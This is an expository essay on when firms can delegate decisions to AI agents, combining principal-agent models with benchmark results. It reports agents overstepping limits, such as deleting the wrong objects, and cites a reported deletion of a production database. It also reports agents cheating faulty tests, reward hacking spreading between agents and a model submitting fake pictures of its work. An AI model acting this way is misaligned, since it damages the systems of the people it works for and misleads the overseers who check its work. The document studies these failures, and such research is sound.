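A manager can delegate a decision and still limit the options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of four situations held and a manager did not. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth their preferences were opposed. The manager could ask for advice or let the worker choose, and could first remove some of the three projects from the list. Given the experiment's payoffs, a manager who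 delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, remove the project the worker prefers in the conflict situation if it is between about 52% and 70%, and leave only one project below that. Managers who delegated did set tighter limits when interests were less aligned, but how often managers delegated rather than asked for advice did not rise or fall significantly with alignment. So people seem to use limits roughly as the theory recommends, even when they do not follow it on whether to delegate. A company can limit an AI agent that places orders in the same way, by giving it a list of permitted suppliers.

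### A capable agent with different values

The models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein assume that the boss knows how far the subordinate's interests differ from hers. A firm rarely knows this about an AI agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its framework, a person is unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and how wide its reach is, meaning which options and problems it has access to.

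They first ask when she should be willing to delegate every decision. This requires nearly perfect alignment. Once she learned what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of options. If she still ranked even one pair differently, she could face a choice between those two options and would want to make it herself.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding for her, but he values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. If Bob shared her values, her average gain would rise to 2.33. With his actual values, it is about 1.92. His knowledge adds 0.33 and his misalignment subtracts 0.42, so she does slightly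 better deciding alone. Delegating would be better if Bob knew a little more or his values were a little closer to hers.

Access to more options can also outweigh misalignment. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones, and both choose equally well. Alice gains an average of 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, so she would still come out ahead by delegating to him if he charged her less than 1.23 per box. But the additional options can also be worse. An agent that can contact 400 suppliers overnight may find a better price, and it may also sign more bad contracts than a human buyer could in a year.

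These results assume that both sides consistently maximize expected value, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of neural networks. They argue that less consistent systems would make broad delegation even harder. They also suggest that firms can learn when to delegate by trial and error, but that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

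*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that continually updates an agent's authority. The firm keeps a reference process, such as an established formula, and takes a weighted average of its recommendation and the agent's. If the agent recommends ordering 400 cartons, the formula gives 300 and the agent's weight is 25%, the firm orders 325. The agent's weight goes up as its evidence proves more informative and down as a risk measure called Belief-at-Risk rises.

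Belief-at-Risk is H(1 + D)C. H is how undecided the firm is about the current situation, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely undecided). D is how sharply its beliefs have just moved, and C is the expected loss given those beliefs. Suppose disrupted supply would cost the chain €1,000 and normal supply nothing. If the chain has steadily put the chance of disruption at 10%, H is 0.47, D is 0 and C is €100, which gives a risk of about 47. If bad news then raises the chance to 40%, H is 0.97, D is 0.31 and C is €400, and the risk rises to about 509. The agent's weight in the decision should then fall, or at least not rise. If the agent reports more confidence and nothing else changes, its weight stays the same, which is a sensible safeguard.

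If the chain's estimated probability of a disruption reached 1, H and Belief-at-Risk would both fall to 0, even though the expected loss would be at its highest. Separate penalties for operational risk in the policy would have to cover that case.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulations. It scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions strongly toward the reference process did better. The comparison somewhat favors Dixon's policy, because the score penalized giving the AI authority when risk was high, which is close to what the policy is designed to optimize.

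The policy handles uncertainty well but goal ambiguity less well, because someone has to enter the loss for each situation, and a chain that has never decided how bad an empty shelf is can't do that. Averaging also works better for quantities than for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a lease.

### When the agent aims off target

A small model can include both a wrong goal and an unclear one. Its numbers are illustrative, not drawn from data. Suppose the agent sees all the facts but aims at slightly the wrong target. It misses by a constant bias b plus a random amount with mean zero and variance s². The random part is goal noise, which arises because the agent interprets an unclear goal a little differently each time. If the loss is the square of the miss, the expected loss is b² + s². A person who investigates gets the answer exactly right but spends time equivalent to a loss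 of 4.

With b = 1 and s² = 0.5, the agent's expected loss is 1.5, which is less than 4, so the firm should delegate. With the same bias and s² = 6, the expected loss is 7, and the person should decide. The two options are equally good at s² = 3.

A firm can correct bias more easily than noise. A buyer who notices that every order is one unit too high can subtract one, which removes b². Subtracting a constant does not reduce goal noise, so at s² = 6 the corrected agent still loses 6.

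The example assumes the person knows the goal. If she has to guess it too, and her guesses have a variance of 3, the loss when she decides is 4 + 3 = 7, the same as when the noisy agent decides. If her guesses are any worse, the firm should delegate even though the goal is unclear. An unclear goal is therefore a reason to keep a decision with a person only if that person understands the goal better than the agent does.

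He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, analyze a similar model that adds the option of acting without investigating. The expected loss from doing so is the variance of the facts. If that variance is only 2, a standing order has a lower expected loss than either the person who investigates or the noisy agent.

They also consider people who overestimate how well an AI system's choices match their own. Suppose a manager thinks each of the agent's misses is half its real size. The loss is the square of the miss, so she estimates the expected loss at a quarter of its true value. If the agent's true loss is 20, she estimates 5 and investigates for herself instead, at a loss of 4. If an improved agent's true loss is 12, she estimates 3, delegates and loses 12. The improvement makes her worse off because it leads her to delegate too early.

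People do seem to make this kind of error. In January 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 Americans to predict how the language model GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the model's. Newer models may well choose more like humans, but participants also tended to predict what they would have chosen themselves, and people could keep doing that however good the models become.

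### What a review is worth

Once a firm has delegated a decision, it can still pay someone to check the result. The value of a review is

(error rate × detection rate × loss) − (correct rate × wrongful-override rate × cost of an override) − review cost.

The detection rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The wrongful-override rate is the share of the agent's correct decisions that the reviewer replaces with worse ones. Field experiments have measured the quality of managers' overrides, but the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

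| | Clear decision | Unclear decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate | 5% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 10% |
| Loss from an uncorrected error | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Correct rate | 95% | 80% |
| Wrongful-override rate | 4% | 20% |
| Cost of a wrongful override | €100 | €100 |
| Review cost | €10 | €10 |
| Value of review | +€16.20 | −€6 |

Reviewing the clear decision prevents €30 of loss on average, causes €3.80 of harm and costs €10. Reviewing the unclear one prevents only €20 of loss and causes €16 of harm. The agent makes four times as many errors on the unclear decision, but the reviewer catches a much smaller share of them and spoils more of the agent's good decisions.

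Other plausible numbers reverse both results. If the agent gets only 1% of clear decisions wrong, each review of one loses about €8. If a reviewer who knows the business well catches 40% of the errors in the unclear case, the review is worth €54. Even with the original 10% detection rate, reviewing the unclear decision is worthwhile if an error costs more than €1,300. When a decision is unclear, agents err more often but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, so knowing that it is unclear doesn't tell a firm whether review will help.

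Even when the value is negative, the firm may do better to limit the agent's options or give the decision back to a person, because without review the agent's errors cost an average of €200 per unclear decision, compared with €50 per clear one.

### Why unclear goals may make misspecification worse

The example assumes that agents make more errors when a decision is unclear. A good argument for this assumption begins with what an instruction leaves out.

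Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every circumstance, and they have long recognized that almost no real contracts are complete. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People who write contracts cannot foresee everything, and what they do foresee may be too costly to write down or enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives are incomplete for similar reasons, so misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

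People usually manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't cover vases, because breaking it could leave them with a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

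Unlike that robot, an agent built on a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and will usually know that people dislike broken vases. But this general knowledge doesn't include how this chain weighs waste against empty shelves, especially if the chain has never decided. The less an instruction specifies, the more the result depends on the agent's defaults, and the more ways those defaults can differ from what the firm wants. In the small model, this means a larger b, a larger s² or both.

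Late feedback adds to the problem. An agent told to "improve relations with local farms" could follow a poor interpretation for a year before anyone had reason to object. By then, a small misreading could have affected thousands of decisions, when quick feedback would have corrected it after ten.

Like the buyer in the yoghurt example, the reviewer has no standard to check against, so the table gives the unclear decision a lower detection rate and a higher wrongful-override rate. Goal ambiguity makes a gap between the agent's goal and the firm's more likely, longer-lasting and harder to see.

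Leaving a goal open can still be sensible, as with the trial of local jams. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. But someone has to revise the instruction later.

### A clear metric that is slightly wrong

A serious objection to this argument is that decisions that look well-structured may be more dangerous to delegate. A clear metric, unlike a vague instruction, gives an agent a score to maximize. If the metric is slightly wrong, an agent that pursues it hard may do more damage than one following a vague instruction.

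Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how this happens with people. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may make them work harder, but it also draws their attention away from curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests leave out. Piece rates can lead factory workers to raise output at the expense of quality or to neglect their machines. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even though the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

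This happens because attention is limited, so effort on the rewarded task comes at the expense of the others. An AI agent may have attention to spare, but the chain's shelf space, cash and warehouse room are still limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models limits of this kind. People care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Because raising one attribute uses resources that could support another, the machine gains by taking resources from the omitted attributes. If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Under further conditions, including that the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

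Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to no more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system raises the first two equally, the total at first improves, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, so someone who checked the results early would conclude that the objective was working. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1.

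Even a small error in the metric can make a machine fail at its task. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine should reach a final goal, but its objective also gives a twentieth of the reward for an intermediate step that is useful only as a means. After reaching the final goal, the machine has to wait a long time before it can get any more reward. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100 and each round takes 100 periods. Pursuing the goal then yields about 1 per period, while staying at the intermediate step yields 5, so the machine stays there forever and never reaches the goal.

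These results concern idealized optimizers, and an agent ordering one night's milk does not optimize without limit. Still, they show how a clear instruction that does not mention waste, as in the yoghurt example, could do more damage the harder an agent pursues it.

The objection does not show that vague goals are safer. An agent told only to "keep us stocked" needs some way to judge its success, and it may well choose the share of products in stock because that is easy to measure. The chain then has a flawed metric that nobody approved and perhaps nobody knows about. A vague goal would protect the chain only if the agent remained unsure what the chain wanted, and so asked or acted cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an agent may value human input if it is designed to treat its objective as an estimate.

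Holmstrom and Milgrom propose designing jobs so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure and another gets the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. By analogy, the chain could let an agent minimize delivery costs and leave relations with farmers to a buyer. This fails if the tasks affect each other, as when the cheapest delivery schedule requires collecting milk at three in the morning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective at regular intervals, before the omitted attributes fall too far. For the chain, that would mean checking waste and complaints every month, even while the in-stock figure was still improving.

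Goal ambiguity and a wrong metric should produce different patterns of failure. If ambiguity is the main problem, errors should fall when a firm states its goal more fully. Researchers have measured this effect in experiments with unclear instructions. If a wrong metric is the main problem, the agent's score should keep rising while the results the firm cares about get worse, and stating the same metric more precisely will not help.

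## Experiments on agents given unclear goals

To test the claim that unclear goals amplify misspecification, researchers can give an agent the same task many times and change only the wording.

### Guessing the target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on unclear instructions in IT operations, the work of keeping a company's software running. Its test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on the same code), undoing a release or silencing an alert. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same while the instruction varies in three ways. It has four levels of clarity about the intended action and four levels of precision about the target, from a full name down to "the old one" when several objects fit. It also places the work on either a contained system or a shared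 one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

The agents could act without asking anyone to confirm. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. If the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed, it overstepped. The last column of the table shows how often the agents acted multiplied by how often they overstepped when they acted.

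| Instruction | Agent acted | Safe success when it acted | Overstepped, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 23% |
| Target least clear | 59.5% | 8.6% | 54% |
| Intent fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 35% |
| Intent least clear | 58.5% | 29.4% | 41% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 38% |
| Shared system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 36% |

An unclear target did by far the most harm. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead. Unclear intent did less harm, because an agent that knows exactly which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. Agents also acted less often when the intent was unclear, so oversteps rose only from 35% to 41% of all runs.

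The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. A careful employee would presumably slow down before touching a system that customers depend on, though the experiment included no people for comparison.

Ji and colleagues found that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. Across all runs, the range was 27% to 46%. The distinction matters when choosing between agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, acted in about 48% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 acted in 83%. Both overstepped about 56% of the time when they acted. Haiku overstepped in fewer runs overall only because it acted less often, and it also completed fewer tasks safely (21% of runs, compared with 37%).

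The reach of the agents' tools mattered more than how dangerous the instruction sounded. On seven kinds of contained object, such as code branches and build files, agents did more than the task needed in 14% to 38% of runs. They did so in 60% of runs on shared systems that control releases and traffic, and in 77% on those that control infrastructure and monitoring. Commands on these shared systems often change settings for everyone, even if the user names a single object. Outside the laboratory, an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted PocketOS's production database. The experiments used different tasks for contained objects and shared systems, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. A firm can still respond by restricting agents' permissions, even if its staff give vague instructions.

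The models tested in UnderSpecBench are weaker than the best current models, which may guess less often or at least guess better. A bigger problem for the amplification claim is that an unclear target differs from an unclear goal. If an agent can't tell which branch is the old one, somebody at the company knows, and that one fact would resolve the ambiguity. Tasks with unclear intent come closer to unclear goals, but the researchers had fixed a single correct action for those beforehand too.

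### Missing goals and missing limits

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete instruction and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. For example, one incomplete version of a request to count the lines in a file asked for a suitable summary, and another named the file without saying what to produce. Each model attempted all seven versions three times in each of four kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 20,160 runs.

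| Instruction | Completed the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was unclear, the agents mostly failed to produce what the user wanted. They broke a limit in 6% to 8% of runs, up from 1.3% with complete instructions. When the instructions left out the limits, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions but broke a limit almost every time.

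That last result is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks, because no agent can obey a rule that nobody has mentioned, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools whose use would break it. But the agent in the yoghurt example was in the same situation, since nobody had told it that waste was expensive. The agents did not infer the missing limits from their general knowledge of what people dislike.

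For a firm, unstated limits may therefore be more dangerous than unstated goals. A manager will notice if a requested report never arrives, but may never find out that the agent read confidential files to write a good one. However, a plausible but wrong report can also go unnoticed, and Huang and colleagues' completion rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that delivered the wrong thing and one that stopped to ask.

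Success on clear tasks did not reliably predict success on unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest, on average, with incomplete ones. Results also varied from run to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best average on incomplete instructions, at 24.8%, but it succeeded in all three attempts only 11% of the time. A firm that tries an agent once on a vague request will therefore learn little about how the agent will perform next time.

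### When agents ask

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked for clarification more often as the target of an instruction became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intent became less clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs when the instruction stated the action fully, 63% at the third level of vagueness and 50% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can easily ask about a missing target by listing the candidates and asking which one the user means, but a very vague intent gives it nothing specific to ask about. If this is right, agents will be worst at asking when the organization most needs them to.

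How often an agent asks for clarification also depends partly on the software it runs in, and so on whoever sets it up. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 32% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex tool but in only about 10% inside another tool, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the reason is that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask. Huang and colleagues found a similar spread with newer models. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 27% of runs in one kind of software and in 9% to 11% in the other three.

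Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked something, they replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the complete instruction. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when limits were missing, mainly because agents rarely asked about limits. The estimate assumes that the user knows the answer and gives it in full. A buyer whose company has never decided how much waste to accept can't do that, so the estimate is too optimistic when the goal itself is undecided.

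*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases in which a capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed to ask a necessary question or asked an unnecessary one. Given three items and told to "clear each one up", the model deleted a usage history without settling what the phrase meant. It then asked about the other two items, but only because it could not find them. In another case, it had all the details of an order but still asked for a customer account number it did not need. These are single cases, but they suggest that a firm cannot rely on an agent's questions to identify which decisions are unclear.

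Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They got better results by training a model, rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. Their experiments involved answering questions rather than taking actions, and the method needs a known correct answer. It could teach an agent to ask which supplier the buyer means, but it is hard to see how it could teach one to ask about a goal that nobody has settled.

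### Whose priorities fill the gap

Managers often face decisions that have no correct answer. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) wrote 20 business dilemmas of this kind, each with two defensible options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem, or halt production and find the source. In every dilemma, one option fits the values that AI companies train into their models, such as safety, honesty and privacy, and the other serves a legitimate business aim. Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and competition.

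With neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose the option that fits the trained values in all 1,000 responses. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini switched its majority recommendation in 25% of the combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%. Neither switched on physical safety or honesty. They differed most when outsiders bore the burden, where GPT-5 mini switched in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%.

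These defaults probably come from training. Park also tested the open model Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions and values. The model preferred the safety-and-honesty type of option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before this training and in 19 after it. When the model initially preferred that type of option, pressure reversed its preference in 67% of cases before the training and 9% after.

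Park also offers a way to estimate in advance how hard it will be to change a model's choice. If the model picks an option with probability p under neutral wording, its distance from an even split is −½ ln[4p(1 − p)], using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so by this estimate a nearly certain model is much harder to move than one that only leans toward an option. The trained Llama model behaved roughly as this predicts. Some form of pressure reversed its recommendation in two of the four dilemmas with distances below 0.3, and in none of the nine with distances above 1.

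In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight general decisions, such as how to cut costs. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. For the trained version, the figures were 28% and 42%, but it was hardly closer to treating the five groups equally. A firm that switched versions would get different priorities without any notice of the change from the software.

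In the small model of an agent that aims off target, an unclear goal appears as random noise. Park's commercial models showed almost no noise. They resolved the same dilemma the same way 50 times out of 50, so any gap between their priorities and the firm's would be a constant bias. A constant bias is better for the firm in one respect, because the firm can correct it after noticing it. But Park's results suggest that a few words of context may not be enough to correct it.

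Whether these defaults are misspecified depends on the firm. Many food companies would want to halt production, and a model that kept recommending a halt under pressure would serve them well. The pressure was also only a sentence or two of background. Nobody told the models that the firm had knowingly accepted the risk, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to a clear instruction. The models were also small and only gave advice.

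### Expecting the agent to agree

A firm is less likely to notice such defaults if its managers don't expect them, and in the experiment by He and colleagues, people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were often far off. In one problem, participants divided 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger. They gave away 27 on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where two players each do better by betraying the other, 57% of participants cooperated. They put the model's chance of cooperating at 51%, but it was 10%. In a problem about risk, they bet 32 of 100 tokens on average and expected the model to bet slightly more, 36, but it bet much less, 12.

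Participants also expected the model to share their own tastes. For every ten additional tokens a participant gave away, they predicted, on average, that the model would give about 3.5 more. This also happened in a version of the problem that participants had not played themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Those who used AI more did not predict more accurately. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted human choices instead, and their own tastes influenced those predictions to a similar degree.

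This habit could hide a disagreement about goals. A finance director who hates waste and a shop manager who hates empty shelves might both approve the same ordering agent, each expecting it to order as they would, and so see no need to settle their disagreement first. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, only people with moderately unusual preferences delegate when they should not, because people with extreme ones notice the mismatch. But their participants were not managers and did not delegate anything, so how often this happens in firms is unknown.

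### When the test is wrong

The opposite worry is that a clear but slightly wrong metric does more damage than a vague goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that gave 20,111 agents such a metric. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The agents could therefore maximize their score only by breaking a clear rule.

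When Vaid added a sentence telling agents running GPT-5.6 Luna that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The sentence only explained the scoring and did not lift the rule or change the task. This is good evidence for the wrong-metric objection, because the agents cheated more when they knew more about how they would be judged.

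Examples had an even larger effect. Among agents that could see teammates' work, 94% cheated when that work included an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it was all honest. Vaid then had an AI reviewer check submissions before other agents saw them. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the record labeled nearly all of them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

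If agents learn from one another's rejected work, an error that a reviewer catches can still cause more errors. The earlier formula leaves these out because it treats each decision separately, so it would overstate the value of a reviewer who catches 99% of errors. The formula would have to count the later errors too, or the firm would have to hide rejected work from the agents. The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% went on to cheat if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

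A note admitting that the test was wrong cut cheating from 86% to 44% for the older GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Firms should probably fix a bad metric rather than tell an agent that it is bad.

Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. Cheating also varied by task. In networks of 256 agents, it spread to 30% of the agents on one problem, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

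All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. No version combined a correct test with a vague goal, so the study shows that a wrong metric can do serious damage, but not that it does more damage than a vague goal.

### Work that only a person can judge

Firms can avoid bad metrics by having people judge the results, but agents are weaker at work that people have to judge. One likely reason is that developers train models partly by trial and reward, which is easiest when a program can check the answer.

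Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes tests by METR, an organization that measures which tasks AI can complete. The length of the tasks that models could finish had been doubling every four months, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires judgment, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at another task that requires judgment, scoring philosophical arguments.

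The Remote Labor Index measures open-ended work on a larger scale, using 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Agents may be further behind on open-ended work than on checkable tasks, but they are improving quickly at both.

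Part of the improvement came from the surrounding software. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The leading model also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

AI did much worse as the final judge. Automated judges that the index's developers had calibrated on older models overstated the success rate of GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model. If a firm uses one agent to review another's open-ended work, the reviewer may lack the same skills that the worker lacks.

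The index provides little evidence about unclear goals, because every project comes with a brief from a client who has already decided what they want, even if only a person can tell whether the result matches it. The projects are also long and require specialist software, so an agent can fail one even when it understands the client. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. Writing the brief is part of that work, and none of these tests measures how well an agent does it.

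### The missing experiment

UnderSpecBench and *AM-Bench* provide strong evidence that incomplete instructions cause errors, because both kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent knew about it. But in both, the researchers knew the correct result and hid part of it from the agent. This supports a narrower version of the amplification claim, in which an organization knows what it wants and fails to say so. The closest evidence for organizations that have not decided what they want is Park's, which shows that models use their own priorities instead, but not how often those priorities differ from what a firm would have chosen.

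A better experiment could simulate the grocery chain's fresh food orders under three conditions. In the first, finance and the shop managers would agree on how much waste to accept and tell the agent. In the second, they would agree but not tell it. In the third, they would never agree. The sales data and the cost of each mistake would be identical in all three. If the agent did worse in the second condition than in the first, that would repeat what UnderSpecBench and *AM-Bench* have already found. If it did even worse in the third, the further decline would be the effect of goal ambiguity itself.

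Scoring the orders would be difficult because there is no correct order without an agreement. The researchers could have finance and the shop managers judge every order independently, then count the orders that both reject. They could also have the two sides negotiate afterwards and compare the agent's orders with what they agree on. Human buyers would have to place orders under the same arrangements to show whether people handle an unclear goal any better. Neither UnderSpecBench nor *AM-Bench* gave its unclear instructions to people.

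Half the agents should also receive a flawed score, such as the share of products in stock. If the amplification claim is right, that score should do the most damage when the managers have never agreed on what they want, because the agent has nothing else to aim at. If it does just as much damage when they have agreed and told the agent, as Vaid's results suggest it might, clear goals protect much less than the claim implies.

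## Experiments on people deciding together with AI

A firm that does not trust an agent to decide alone usually adds a person who reads the agent's suggestion and makes the final decision. Whether this helps depends on what the pair is compared with. The pair achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation may be enough for a firm that has only ever had people placing its orders. A firm deciding whether its agent needs a reviewer has to look for synergy, because if the pair does worse than the agent alone, the firm is paying a reviewer who makes the results worse.

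### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a buyer does when she approves an agent's orders.

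The experiments measured different outcomes, such as accuracy, errors and quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If buyers with AI help score 70 out of 100 on average, the AI alone scores 74, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is −0.4. A correction for small samples multiplies g by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of participants, so with 80 participants g hardly changes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

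The table compares the pair with whichever partner did better alone, so a positive g means synergy.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

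On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help outscored about 74% of people without it. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not.

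We can infer little about any particular job from the overall average, because it depends on which tasks researchers happened to choose. The AI was better than the person at the task in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If the person had been better in two-thirds of them, the average would probably have been positive.

Average accuracy can also obscure rare but serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in high-stakes work, a firm may still want a person involved who slightly lowers average accuracy if she prevents a few very serious errors. Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which would not show this benefit.

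### The same AI on two tasks

In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, the same arrangement helped with one task and hurt with another. Participants from the same pool did several tasks on the same kind of screen, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

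In the hotel experiment, AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. A company that compared only people with and without AI would miss this. For every 100 reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they corrected its errors. Under the formula for the value of a review, their reviews therefore had negative value, even before counting the reviewer's time. Field experiments measure the same balance when managers override algorithms at work.

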